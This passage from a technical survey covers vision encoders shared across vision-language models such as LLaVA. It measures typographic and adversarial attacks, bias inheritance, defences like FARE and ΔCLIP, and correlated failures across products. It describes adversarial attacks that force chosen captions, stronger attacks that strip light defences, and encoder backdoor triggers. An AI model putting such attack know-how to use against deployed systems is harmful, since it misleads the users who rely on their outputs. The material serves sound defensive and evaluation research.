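The researchers also trained a version of LLaVA-1.5-7B with CLIPA in place of OpenAI's encoder. CLIPA has a very similar architecture but was trained differently. On its own, it was right 74.8% of the time with the word visible, more than twice as often as OpenAI's encoder. But the LLaVA built on it scored 45.5%, compared with 54.7% for the original. That version also did worse with the word covered (89.7% compared with 97.2%) and on several unrelated benchmarks.

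This single swap doesn't show that the encoder is irrelevant. LLaVA's developers chose its training settings for OpenAI's encoder, and the researchers didn't adjust them for CLIPA. The test of the encoder alone also used its vector for the whole image, whereas LLaVA uses patch tokens. A probe on the patch tokens would better show what the language model receives. On two other collections of photographs with misleading words, the two versions of LLaVA scored within about one point of each other.

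*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, April 2026) is a broader evaluation of 22 models from seven families. It tested image classification, segmentation and question answering, using misleading words, unaltered photographs that are hard to classify, and generated images designed to cause errors. SigLIP 2 models did best overall. Maps of what influenced the output showed attention moving from the object to the writing, most strongly in CLIP.

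Robust CLIP encoders, which are trained to resist tiny pixel changes, often did worse than ordinary CLIP. They correctly classified only 31.6% of photographs containing misleading labels. Their training evidently doesn't protect them from a legible word, which is a much larger change to the image.

The question-answering results can't show which encoder is best, because the SigLIP entries used a modern language model, Gemma 2, while the CLIP entries used an older question-answering network. Classification gives a clearer comparison because it involved no separate language model, but the encoders still differed in training data and training method.

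### Measuring social bias in an encoder

A common measure of social bias is the embedding association test. It compares two groups of images or words, X and Y, such as photographs of young and old people, with two sets of attributes, A and B, such as pleasant and unpleasant scenes. For each item w in the groups, the tester calculates

s(w, A, B) = mean over a in A of cos(w, a) − mean over b in B of cos(w, b).

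A positive value means that the encoder places w closer to the pleasant scenes. The strength of the bias, called the effect size, is

d = [mean of s over X − mean of s over Y] / standard deviation of s over X and Y together.

In an invented example, photographs of young people have an average s of 0.03, those of old people average 0.01, and the standard deviation is 0.025, so d is (0.03 − 0.01) / 0.025 = 0.8. Dividing by the standard deviation lets us compare encoders whose cosine similarities cover different ranges.

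*Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of 26 bias tests on 131 CLIP models. Some tests concerned race, gender and age, and others compared flowers with insects or musical instruments with weapons. In 79% of the 3,406 results, the bias was in the same direction as earlier research had found in people. The strongest associations were in the object tests, where a bias in favor of flowers over insects is harmless.

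Training data predicted the bias better than anything else. Effect sizes were about 0.35 higher in models trained on OpenAI's CLIP data than in models trained on Conceptual 12M, a dataset whose creators had replaced people's names with "person". They were 0.61 higher in models trained on data that a neural network had selected to improve accuracy. Architecture, model size and dataset size had no statistically significant effect. A larger encoder trained on the same data is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

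Ghate and colleagues also compared bias with accuracy on 35 classification and search tasks. More accurate models had stronger associations for flowers and insects (correlations of 0.44 to 0.69) and for instruments and weapons (0.71 to 0.82). For people, accuracy had a correlation of 0.35 with racial bias in image-only tests. Most of the other correlations for race and age weren't significant, and two for gender were negative, meaning that more accurate models linked men more strongly with pleasant things.

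These correlations don't show that a biased encoder makes a biased product, because the researchers measured task accuracy and not how errors differed between groups. To find out whether it does, a tester has to compare the product's error rates, or the content of its answers, across groups.

The measured bias also depends on the type of input. Images of older people had more pleasant associations than images of younger people, while the text tests showed the opposite. LLaVA uses only CLIP's image encoder, so results that depend on the text encoder don't apply to it directly, and only 5 of the 26 tests used images alone.

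A tester can extend this separation to a whole LVLM. In one run, the tester shows the model a photograph of a person and asks, for example, whether the person would be a good manager. In another, the tester replaces the photograph with a grey square and describes the person in writing. If the answers differ between groups in both runs, the language model is probably part of the cause. If they differ only with photographs, the tester should measure the difference in the encoder and then try a swap. The description needs to be neutral, or it could introduce its own bias.

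### Whether later training removes a bias

A developer may hope that training the later parts on balanced data will remove an encoder's bias. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, explain why this can fail using a simple linear classifier. Its score for an image x is w·x, where w is its list of weights. Each training step on an image x_i with label y_i changes w by a multiple of

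(σ(w·x_i) − y_i) · x_i,

where σ turns the score into a probability. Every change is therefore a multiple of some training image. If the classifier is biased towards a feature v that is at right angles to every new training image, then x_i·v = 0 each time, and w·v never changes. The new training can't remove the bias because none of the new images contains the feature.

To test this in real networks, the researchers added a yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, so that the network learned to associate the square with dogs. They then adapted the network to other tasks whose training images had no square. The square still caused errors when only the last layer was retrained, which is equivalent to freezing the encoder. Retraining every layer reduced the errors but did not remove the bias.

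Next, they added the square equally often to new training images from every class, so that it no longer predicted the class. This fully removed the bias when they retrained every layer, but not when they kept the encoder frozen. A developer who knows about a bias can therefore correct it most reliably by retraining the encoder on data in which the misleading feature appears equally often in every class.

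Biases involving people behaved similarly. Salman and colleagues trained a network to judge whether faces were old or young, using photographs in which most of the men were old and most of the women were young. They then froze all but the last layer and retrained it on equal numbers of old and young men and women. The network still tended to label men "old" and women "young". This shows that such a bias can survive retraining, but it doesn't show how large the bias would be in a typical product, because the researchers had deliberately exaggerated the original imbalance.

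They also found the effect without adding any bias themselves. An ordinary ImageNet network associates a chain-link pattern with fences. After the researchers adapted it to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with no fence category, overlaying the pattern still changed its predictions. The pattern didn't have this effect on a network trained only on CIFAR-10. These experiments used image classifiers, mostly a small convolutional network, so the amount of retraining needed for an LVLM could be quite different.

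### Bias passed on through filtered data

Filtering training data with CLIP can pass its biases to models that don't contain it. The data usually consists of images from the web with their alt text, the description that a web page supplies for an image, and much of that text is useless. A pair of image x and text t passes the filter if

cos(f_image(x), f_text(t)) ≥ θ,

where f_image and f_text are CLIP's two encoders and θ is a threshold. The creators of LAION-400M set θ at 0.3. For DataComp, another large dataset, the researchers chose a threshold that keeps the highest-scoring 30% of pairs. If CLIP represents some people or languages poorly, their pairs tend to score lower even when the text is accurate, and the next model sees fewer of them.

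In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) repeated this filtering on 12.8 million pairs from CommonPool, the collection DataComp was made from. The filter kept 48% of the pairs with English text and a smaller share in every other common language. It was more likely to remove pairs whose text mentioned gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender people than pairs with other identity words.

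The filter also widened the gap in numbers between men and women. Among about 11,000 images with a single face, software labelled 42% more faces as male than as female before filtering and 64% more afterwards. Women over 20 were less likely than men of the same age to pass the filter, but girls were more likely to pass than boys.

The filter passed images grouped as Black most often, followed by Latino, White and then Asian, so it didn't simply favour the majority. White faces still made up most of the images that passed because they had made up about two-thirds of the originals.

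The demographic labels are rough because Hong and colleagues inferred gender, age and race with automated tools, which make more mistakes for some groups than others, and used keywords to identify other groups. The differences also don't prove that CLIP treats the groups differently. Pictures of one group might come from websites with worse alt text, and even a fair filter would then remove more of them. In either case, the dataset loses more of that group's pictures.

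The tests with misleading words provide evidence that filtering training data can change the next model's behaviour. Westerhoff and colleagues compared encoders with the same architecture, ViT-B/16, trained on different selections from CommonPool. When the misleading word was visible, the encoder trained on unfiltered data was right 88.7% of the time, and the one trained on data selected with OpenAI's CLIP was right 71.2% of the time. Using less data didn't cause the drop, since encoders trained on three selections made without CLIP scores were right 90% to 92% of the time. All of these encoders were about 98% accurate with the word covered.

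Filtering with CLIP also lowered the score of a larger encoder, ViT-L/14, from 74.7% to 57.6%. This is probably because CLIP rates pairs highly when the caption appears as writing in the image, so the filtered data contains more of them and the new encoder also learns to rely on writing. The effect depends on the details of the filter. A selection modelled on LAION's filter, which also uses CLIP, lowered the smaller encoder's score to 79.2% but left the larger one's almost unchanged at 74.9%.

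The equality argument doesn't cover inheritance through filtered training data, because the new encoder may separate images that CLIP merges. Comparing weights won't reveal this inheritance, so a tester has to check the dataset's documentation for which model filtered the data and at what threshold. The best test compares the encoder with one that has the same architecture and training but learned from unfiltered data, as the CommonPool encoders allow. Most commercial products have no such encoder for comparison, so the tester can only measure the product's errors and record the filter as a possible cause.

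## Choosing a defence

A developer who finds an inherited fault can replace the encoder with a robust one, retrain the encoder as part of the product, add a second encoder, or filter images before they reach the encoder. Without access to the product's weights, the developer can only filter images. The choice also depends on the fault, because a defence that works against adversarial examples may do nothing about a blind spot or a bias. Most research on these defences concerns adversarial examples.

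### How FARE makes a replacement that fits

Replacing an encoder usually means retraining the later parts of the product. A developer can avoid this only if the new encoder gives ordinary images nearly the same vectors as the original did. TeCoA doesn't fully preserve these vectors. It trains the encoder to match adversarial images to the right ImageNet labels by cosine similarity, which ignores the length of a vector. The lengths can therefore change during training, and LLaVA's projector is sensitive to them.

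Schlarmann and colleagues designed FARE in 2024 to avoid this. It starts with a copy of CLIP's encoder and trains the copy on photographs without labels. For each photograph x, the loss is

L(x) = max ‖f_new(z) − f_old(x)‖², taken over every z with ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε,

where f_old is the original encoder, which stays frozen, and f_new is the copy. Training alternates between two steps. The software first searches for the altered image z whose new output is furthest from the original encoder's output for the clean photograph. It then adjusts the copy's weights to reduce that distance.

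The unaltered photograph x is one of the permitted values of z, so the loss can be small only if the new encoder also agrees with the old one on clean images, which is why it works with existing products. If f_new(z) is close to f_old(x) for every slight alteration z, each product receives nearly the same vectors as it would have received from the clean image. Products inherit a shared encoder's robustness as well as its vulnerabilities, so a developer can protect many products with one robust encoder.

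Schlarmann and colleagues also prove a limit on how much the new encoder can change CLIP's image-caption similarities. If an image's new vector differs from the old one by 5% of its length, the cosine with any caption changes by at most 0.10. This guarantee is weak because even well-matched pairs often have a cosine of only about 0.3.

The training took two passes over ImageNet, with ten search steps per image. It used about 0.2% of the computation that went into the original CLIP, which would be about six processor-days given the earlier figure of roughly 3,000 for CLIP. Schlarmann and colleagues saved memory by computing the loss on the class token alone. LLaVA reads the patch tokens, but including them in the loss brought no improvement in early experiments. To use the retrained encoder, a developer replaces the original encoder's weights and leaves the projector and language model unchanged.

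### What LLaVA gains and loses

The table shows LLaVA-1.5-7B's average score on two captioning tasks and two question-answering tasks. The attacker had all of the product's weights and knew the correct answers. The average combines CIDEr scores with percentage accuracy, so it isn't a percentage, and captioning has more influence on it.

| Encoder in LLaVA | Clean images | Attacked at 2/255 | Attacked at 4/255 |
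|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 61.6 | 28.3 | 19.0 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 55.2 | 33.1 | 24.0 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 |

Training with a larger perturbation budget increases robustness but reduces clean performance. *LORE* (2025) criticizes FARE for having no explicit mechanism to balance the two, so developers using FARE control the trade-off mainly through the training budget.

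Even the stronger version of FARE is only partly robust. An attack at 4/255 still lowers its average score from 65.0 to 26.3, a loss of 60%, and each of the four tasks loses between 55% and 63%. Some of the remaining question-answering score probably comes from guesses that don't need the image. Training reduces the encoder's sensitivity but doesn't eliminate it, and the attacker searches each image for what remains. The requirement to stay close to the original encoder may also limit how much training can change.

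These figures are for an attacker with full access to the new product. In the transfer tests, adversarial images made on the original CLIP hardly affected it, but those made on another robust encoder did.

Forcing an exact sentence is much harder than spoiling a caption, because the attacker needs precise control over the encoder's output. Schlarmann and colleagues tried six sentences on 25 photographs each, at 4/255. All 150 attempts succeeded against the original encoder, three against FARE trained at 2/255, and none against FARE trained at 4/255. Zero successes in 150 attempts is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2%.

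Later tests confirmed the 0% at that budget but found that attacks succeed more often at larger ones. In *Robust-LLaVA* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025), the attack forced the chosen sentence in 12% of attempts at 8/255. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reported a rate of 1.7% at 8/255 with half as many search steps, and 65% at 16/255. A person might notice a change of 16/255, but many products process images that nobody looks at.

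### Hidden costs of the replacement

Accuracy falls much more on some kinds of image than the average suggests. FARE trained at 4/255 lowered CLIP's accuracy from 62.6% to 18.3% on a ten-category test of satellite photographs, and from 77.9% to 63.8% on car models. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) attributes such losses to using a stand-in classification dataset, usually ImageNet, which differs greatly from the image-caption pairs that CLIP learned from. A developer of a specialized product should therefore test the replacement encoder on that product's own images.

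Lower image resolution adds to the loss of accuracy. Schlarmann and colleagues trained FARE on 224-pixel images, whereas the standard LLaVA-1.5 takes 336-pixel images. *Double Visual Defense* reports that the standard model correctly answered 46.1% of questions about text in images, compared with 27.1% for LLaVA with FARE.

Bad weather may cause more trouble than attackers for a product with an outdoor camera. *Robust-LLaVA* found that as simulated fog went from mild to severe, captioning scores fell by 14% with ordinary CLIP and 84% with FARE. With JPEG compression, the fall was slightly smaller for FARE (8%) than for CLIP (11%). The fog result fits what Jia and colleagues found for natural variation.

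FARE also preserves the original encoder's faults, because it is trained to match that encoder's output for clean images. Two photographs that get nearly identical vectors from CLIP will probably get similar vectors from FARE too, and any social bias in the original vectors is likely to remain.

### Better fine-tuning

In *AdPO*, Liu, Gui and colleagues (2026) compared descriptions instead of vectors, which FARE compares. They joined CLIP's encoder to a small language model, which described a clean and an attacked version of each photograph. They then trained only the encoder, teaching the model to prefer its description of the clean image to its description of the attacked one, and to produce the clean description even from the attacked image. Finally, they moved the encoder into LLaVA-1.5-7B.

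On the same four tasks, AdPO's scores average 75.1 on clean images and 32.7 at 4/255, compared with 71.1 and 20.1 for FARE trained with the same budget. AdPO thus keeps nearly all of the original clean performance and protects better than FARE. However, the comparison may overstate AdPO's advantage, because its FARE scores are identical to those published in 2024 and its description of the attack doesn't mention the final high-precision stage that Schlarmann and colleagues used.

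AdPO is also weakest where a false caption is most believable. In one published failure, the caption described people "playing" on a busy street instead of "walking" down it. A user would be much less likely to notice that error than an unrelated sentence about the stock market.

Other researchers are still developing this approach. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) also trains CLIP's encoder once and swaps it into LLaVA, on the grounds that training a separate robust model for each task would take too many resources.

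### Encoders that are robust from the start

Wang, Xie and colleagues instead trained an encoder, ΔCLIP, on adversarial images from the beginning. They used the standard CLIP objective, but altered each image to make it match the wrong caption. Training used about 5.8 billion samples and took about a week on a large cluster of Google TPUs. They then trained LLaVA with the finished encoder. In a second version, they also attacked the images during LLaVA's training. The table gives averages over the same four tasks, calculated from their results.

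| Encoder in LLaVA | Clean images | Attacked at 4/255 | Attacked at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 77.3 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 65.5 | 30.9 | 17.9 |
| ΔCLIP | 79.4 | 62.9 | 45.0 |
| ΔCLIP, with attacks at 8/255 during LLaVA's training | 70.6 | 61.5 | 50.3 |

With ΔCLIP, LLaVA loses only 21% of its score at 4/255, and its clean score is slightly higher than with the original encoder. The comparison favours ΔCLIP somewhat, because it is larger than the other encoders and takes larger images.

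ΔCLIP's main disadvantage is that its training doesn't keep its vectors close to the original CLIP's. Wang, Xie and colleagues suggest it as a drop-in replacement for CLIP, which is reasonable for a new product. But an existing LLaVA would need a new projector and probably further training of its language model, so FARE is easier to install in a finished product.

### What stronger attacks changed

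In June 2026, Malik and colleagues tested several robust encoders with a standard attack and the stronger two-stage attack described earlier. They retrained FARE at 336 pixels to match LLaVA and compared it with AdvXLCLIP-L, an encoder trained on adversarial images from the start. AdvXLCLIP-L has the same architecture as CLIP ViT-L/14, so size can't explain the difference in scores. Captioning scores are averages over two tasks and question-answering scores over four, with attacks at 8/255.

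| Encoder in LLaVA | Captions: clean | Standard attack | Stronger attack | Questions: clean | Standard attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.3 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 54.6 | 12.5 | 0 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 87.6 | 39.0 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 25.9 | 14.2 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 64.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 32.5 | 25.9 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, with attacks during LLaVA's training | 92.1 | 65.3 | 43.5 | 49.4 | 34.0 | 30.2 |

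Much of the apparent protection from light fine-tuning disappeared under the stronger attack, which removed two-thirds of FARE's remaining captioning score. The newer, robustly pretrained encoder also scored lower but kept its advantage, with more than three times FARE's score. Malik and colleagues found that AdPO did better than FARE but was still similarly limited under the stronger attack. They attribute this to the requirement to stay close to CLIP's original vectors.

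Newer encoder-only attacks also weaken some defences more than others. *PA-Attack* (2026) reports that its attack reduces COCO captioning scores much further than VEAttack does against TeCoA (to 25.8, compared with 43.9), but only slightly further against FARE (to 47.5, compared with 51.1).

A robust encoder can still work poorly in an LVLM. Malik and colleagues also tried one trained only to classify attacked ImageNet photographs. With it, LLaVA's captioning score was 54.3 on clean images and 7.3 under the stronger attack, both lower than with FARE. They suggest a check that takes little compute and can be done before building the product: train a linear map from the new encoder's vectors to CLIP's, then measure how well the result classifies attacked images. The encoders that did well on this check also performed better in LLaVA.

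### Retraining within the product

A developer who controls the whole training process can include adversarial images when training the product to answer questions, but this doesn't work if the encoder is already fragile. When Malik and colleagues tried it with ordinary CLIP, LLaVA's clean captioning score fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and the stronger attack still reduced performance to zero. Wang, Xie and colleagues report that their attempt with ordinary CLIP produced a model that didn't work at all.

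The same training helps when the encoder is robust, as the last row of the table shows. Malik and colleagues got their best results by keeping the robust encoder frozen and training only the projector and language model. When they also updated the encoder, the captioning score under the stronger attack fell from 43.5 to 35.1, so freezing an encoder can preserve its robustness as well as its faults.

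A well-funded team could afford the computation. Training one of the versions in *Double Visual Defense* took a day and a half on 32 A5000 GPUs, or 48 GPU-days. Training the ordinary LLaVA-1.5 took under nine GPU-days on the faster A100.

A developer whose product has its own retrained encoder can't simply install a robust CLIP, but can fine-tune that encoder in the same way. Schlarmann and colleagues suggest doing this with FARE after the LVLM is finished. Liu, Gui and colleagues tried FARE and AdPO on Qwen2.5-VL, which originally scored 124.3 on COCO. With FARE, it scored 118.5 on clean images and 61.8 under attack. With AdPO, it scored 124.8 and 78.3.

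Training against small pixel changes won't necessarily remove a backdoor or a bias. A patch trigger changes some pixels by far more than 4/255, so the training never includes it. Backdoors and biases need retraining designed for them, such as the cleaning methods for poisoned encoders or retraining on balanced data for a known bias.

### Adding a second encoder

Two encoders could be safer than one if an attacker has to fool both. *Robust-LLaVA* tested this by giving LLaVA the outputs of two encoders at once, each with its own projector. The table shows averages over two captioning tasks and one question-answering task. ViT-G and ViT-H are large encoders trained on adversarial images from the start.

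| Encoders in LLaVA | Clean images | Attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 85.5 | 10.0 |
| FARE | 73.5 | 37.4 |
| Robust ViT-G | 66.6 | 53.6 |
| Robust ViT-G and original CLIP | 85.5 | 12.7 |
| Robust ViT-G and FARE | 74.5 | 39.9 |
| Robust ViT-G and robust ViT-H | 65.4 | 55.3 |

Each mixed pair was only slightly more robust than its weaker member. The pair that included ordinary CLIP had the same clean score as CLIP alone, which suggests the language model had learned to rely mainly on CLIP's more detailed output. If so, the attacker needed to corrupt only that output. This test used the weaker standard attack, and a stronger one would probably leave even less robustness.

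The result applies to products that combine the encoders' outputs. A developer could instead run two complete models and send an image for review when their answers differ. An attacker would then have to make both models give the same wrong answer, which should be harder if their encoders were trained differently. *Robust-LLaVA* didn't test that arrangement, which would roughly double the computation for each image.

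A second encoder helps more with blind spots than with attacks, because blind spots don't involve an attacker looking for the weaker encoder. For example, adding DINOv2 to LLaVA-1.5 improved its score on CLIP-blind pairs. The developer still has to train a projector for the new encoder and retrain the language model to use both.

### Filtering images

The simplest filter adds random noise to each image before the encoder receives it. Malik and colleagues tested this on LLaVA with ordinary CLIP. The filter needed no training and almost no extra computation. Performance on clean images fell only slightly, while performance under attack rose from near zero to about the level of robust models.

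The noise works because an adversarial change is finely tuned. A little noise barely changes the representation of an ordinary photograph, but it tends to move the representation of an attacked one back towards that of the original. Adding noise raised the average cosine similarity between the features of clean and attacked images from 0.53 to 0.71. With the robust encoder, the similarity was already about 0.95, so noise could do little to improve it.

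An attacker who expects noise can search for a change that survives it by averaging over many noisy copies. Malik and colleagues tested this attack, and the noise still helped substantially. However, they say the protection doesn't extend to an attacker who has full knowledge of the system and adapts to the defence. Noise is therefore a useful temporary measure for a team that can't change the model, but a poor choice as the only protection for a product that people have a strong reason to attack.

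Warning the language model that an image may have been tampered with needs even fewer resources but helps very little. In *Robust-LLaVA*, such a warning raised the captioning score under attack from 3.0 to 5.0 with ordinary CLIP.

### Getting a fix to products already in use

A robust encoder protects only the products whose developers install it. Each product contains its own copy of the weights, often in the same files as the language model, and a new upstream release doesn't change those copies. Someone who downloaded LLaVA before FARE existed still has the original CLIP. The fix may also have to pass from the encoder's publisher to the maker of an LVLM, and then to everyone who built on that LVLM.

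An automatic update could cause problems if a product's installer fetched an encoder by name and received ΔCLIP instead of CLIP, because the old projector couldn't use the new encoder's vectors. Sharing one encoder may make a repair easier to develop, but every product still needs testing before it can use the repair.

A version record would let a developer check whether a fix applies. For each release of a product, it should list the encoder's exact version, a hash of the encoder's weights alone, the image size, the layer that the product reads, and any stages in which the developer retrained the encoder. Without this record, someone has to extract and compare the weights, as described earlier, for every product that might be affected.

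Publishers could then notify the developers who build on their encoders. A useful notice would list the hashes of the affected encoders, describe the fault and the test that reveals it, and name a replacement for each image size. It should also give each replacement's scores on clean inputs, so that developers can see how much performance they would lose by switching. For a backdoor, the hashes would be enough to identify affected products, so the publisher could withhold the trigger while developers replaced the encoder.

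Notices can't reach people who never declared which encoder they used, and those who receive one don't have to act on it. Schlarmann and colleagues acknowledge that most users of machine-learning models won't give up ordinary performance for robustness. FARE trained at 4/255 lowers LLaVA's four-task average by about 11 points, so many developers may reasonably wait for a replacement with a smaller drop.

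### Matching the defence to the situation

| Situation | Suitable choice | Main cost | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished product with a frozen, published CLIP encoder | Install a FARE or AdPO encoder of the right image size | Some clean performance, especially on specialized images for FARE | Strong attacks on the new encoder; original biases and blind spots |
| New product that may face attacks | Build on an encoder trained robustly from the start, and keep it frozen | Training the later parts around it | Substantial losses at 8/255 and above |
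| Product with its own retrained encoder | Apply FARE or AdPO to that encoder | Access to the weights, further training and a full retest | As for a finished product |
| Blind spots, with no attacker | Add an encoder trained in a different way | Retraining, and more computation per image | Attacks on the weaker encoder |
| Known bias in the encoder | Retrain the encoder on balanced data | Suitable data and a full retest | Biases nobody has measured |
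| Altered copy of a published encoder | Restore the publisher's original and check its hash | Little, if the version matches | Poisoned data in the original |
| No access to the weights | Add noise to incoming images | A small loss on clean images | Attackers who adapt to the noise |

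## Judging whether widespread sharing makes failures systemic

A developer chooses a defence for one product, but thousands of products built on the same encoder may together create a danger greater than the sum of their separate faults. People who think they do often call this a monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop that one disease can wipe out.

"Systemic" can refer to several claims. Products that share a component may fail the same people, leaving someone rejected by one product without an alternative. A shared algorithm may lead to worse decisions overall, even if it is the most accurate one available to each user. One attack may also work against many targets. Any of these claims can be true without the others. Much of the evidence comes from language models or hiring rather than image encoders.

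### Failing the same people everywhere

*Picking on the Same Person* introduced the term "outcome homogenization" for the first claim, along with a way to measure it. If k products all process the same people's images, the measure is

H = (share of people whom all k products fail) / (r_1 × r_2 × … × r_k),

where r_i is the share of people whom product i fails. The denominator is the share who would fail everywhere if the products' failures were independent. A ratio of 1 is what chance would produce, and anything higher means that the products tend to fail the same people.

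Suppose three banking apps each compare a selfie with an identity card, and each wrongly rejects 10% of honest customers. If their errors were independent, all three would reject the same customer 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 of the time, or 0.1%. If all three actually reject 4% of customers, the ratio of the observed rate to the expected rate is 0.04 / 0.001 = 40. Among 100,000 customers, 4,000 can't use any of the apps, compared with the 100 expected if errors were independent.

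The ratio is hard to interpret without the failure rates. No more than 10% of customers can fail everywhere in this example, so H can't exceed 100. If each app rejected only 1%, H could reach 10,000, and a ratio of 40 would mean 4 customers in 100,000 failed everywhere. A tester should report the share of people who fail everywhere as well as the ratio.

Comparing groups can completely miss cases where every product fails the same people. In an example from the paper, two products both misclassify Alice and Bob, and both get Angelique and Bernardo right. Alice and Angelique belong to one group, Bob and Bernardo to the other. Each product fails half of each group, so the group version of the measure is 1, the value expected by chance. But both products fail the same half of the people, compared with the quarter expected by chance, so H for individuals is 2.

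### What happened when classifiers shared CLIP

The researchers expected sharing more components to raise the ratio. They tested this with CLIP ViT-B/16 and CelebA, a collection of labelled photographs of celebrities. One classifier judged whether the person was wearing earrings, and another judged whether they were wearing a necklace. A failure counted as systemic if both classifiers were wrong about the same person.

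They built the classifiers in three ways, with five training runs for each. The first kept CLIP frozen and trained only a linear classifier on its output. The second retrained all of CLIP's weights. The third used CLIP's architecture but started from random weights and trained on CelebA alone. They predicted the highest ratio for frozen CLIP and the lowest for the networks trained from scratch.

The researchers were surprised to find that the networks trained from scratch had the highest ratio, followed by frozen CLIP and then retrained CLIP. They suggest that the networks trained from scratch all learned quirks of CelebA, while CLIP's much broader training kept the other classifiers from doing so. If that is right, the experiment compared two kinds of sharing, because the networks without CLIP still shared all their training photographs.

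The comparison between the two CLIP versions is more useful for deciding whether to freeze an encoder, and its result matched the prediction. A similar experiment with the language model RoBERTa and four text datasets also gave the highest ratio when the model was frozen. But a method that left 99.92% of RoBERTa's weights unchanged produced about the same ratio as retraining them all, so the share of unchanged weights is a poor guide to how often products will fail together.

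The same paper has stronger evidence about shared training data. The researchers trained small models on credit, census and law-school records, using either the same people's records for every model or different people's records from the same population. Using the same records generally raised the ratio, even when it didn't affect accuracy, so a buyer who compared only accuracy scores wouldn't notice the increase.

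The CLIP experiment is limited evidence about real products because it covered only one encoder, one collection and two easy questions. The researchers had also planned to include eyeglasses and neckties, but dropped them because no one was misclassified on all four. The two remaining classifiers answered different questions, whereas three banks that reject the same customer have all answered the same one. Nobody appears to have published an equivalent measurement for LVLMs that share an encoder.

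### Hard images can look like a shared fault

A high ratio doesn't prove that a shared component is to blame. Suppose the three banking apps have completely separate encoders, but 10% of the selfies are blurred. Each app fails on 73% of blurred selfies and 3% of clear ones, which again averages 10%. For any given selfie, the apps fail independently. The share that fails everywhere is

0.1 × 0.73³ + 0.9 × 0.03³ ≈ 0.039,

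so H is about 39, almost the same as in the first example. The cause is the blur.

Earlier studies found that language models agree far more than their accuracy alone would predict. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the answers of 72 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and of 451 models to a harder set. When the analysis also allowed for some questions being harder than others, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and in some cases the models agreed slightly less than predicted.

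That isn't conclusive, because the analysis has to infer a question's difficulty from how many models get it wrong. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions it affects look hard. In a second experiment, Jo and colleagues trained 57 models to predict people's incomes, 40 of which were random forests. When they analysed the random forests alone, the excess agreement was indistinguishable from noise. It reappeared once they added other types of model, which got some of the "hard" cases right. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain any pattern of agreement, so choosing a baseline always requires judgement.

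A tester can partly separate the effect of a shared encoder from the difficulty of the photographs by giving the same photographs to two sets of products, one with the same encoder and one with different encoders but similar failure rates. If each set has three products that each fail on 10% of the photographs, all three would fail on 0.1% if their failures were independent. If the actual rate is 39 times that in the first set and 30 times that in the second, sharing the encoder accounts for roughly 0.9 percentage points of the first set's 3.9%. This comparison is easier with images than in hiring or lending because a tester can send the same photograph to every product, whereas *Picking on the Same Person* warns that privacy rules may prevent researchers from linking one person's results across companies.

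### Different products also fail together

Commercial products can have many failures in common even when nobody has shown that they share a component. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) used records of commercial services from 2020 to 2022. On four collections of face photographs, all three emotion-recognition services failed on 6.6% to 18.1% of the images, depending on the collection. Across the study's image, speech and text tasks, both of the other services often failed on about half of the inputs that the most accurate service got wrong.

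Some of those failures may come from the labels. People disagree about what emotion a face shows, and when a photograph's label is doubtful, the more sensible answer counts as an error for every service that gives it.

Evidence from language models suggests that buying from different companies only partly solves the problem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at questions that two models both got wrong. The models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the one-third expected by chance when there are three wrong answers to choose from. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and, even after controlling for company, between more accurate models. The reanalysis by Jo and colleagues applies here too, since otherwise unrelated models can give the same wrong answer when it is especially plausible.

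Kim and colleagues also simulated firms that used language models to rank real résumés, with each firm interviewing its top quarter. If 20 firms all used one ranking, 75% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. If each firm instead ranked applicants independently at random, only 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, would get none. When each firm picked a language model at random from a varied set, around 20% got no interview, far fewer than with one shared ranking but far more than with independent decisions.

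### What retraining can and can't separate

Developers whose products must share data or an encoder might still reduce joint failures by training the remaining parts separately. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) worked out when this can succeed. They study a developer who has one dataset and wants k accurate models that rarely all fail on the same input. Their results are mathematical and cover yes-or-no classification.

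Some failures come from gaps in the training data. Suppose one person in 1,000 wears a particular kind of head covering, and the developer trains on 1,000 randomly chosen photographs. The chance that none of them shows the head covering is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If none does, every model trained on those photographs may fail the people who wear it, however many times the developer repeats the training. Only more data helps, and each additional 1,000 photographs multiplies the chance of missing the head covering by about 0.37.

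Other failures come from random choices made during training, such as the starting weights. Here, training again with new random choices can help. Cohen and colleagues prove this for learning methods that are stable in a particular sense. With the random choices held fixed, the method must give the same answer for an input when trained on two different samples, with probability at least 1 − ρ. If a single model fails on the input with probability q, which must be below one half, then for a share of at least 1 − √ρ of possible training sets, the chance that all k models fail is at most

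(2q + √ρ)^k.

With q = 0.05, ρ = 0.01 and three models, the limit is 0.2³, or 0.8%, for at least 90% of training sets, whereas three copies of one model would all fail 5% of the time. But meeting the stability requirement can take a lot of data, and Cohen and colleagues say that training each model on a separate part of the data is usually more efficient.

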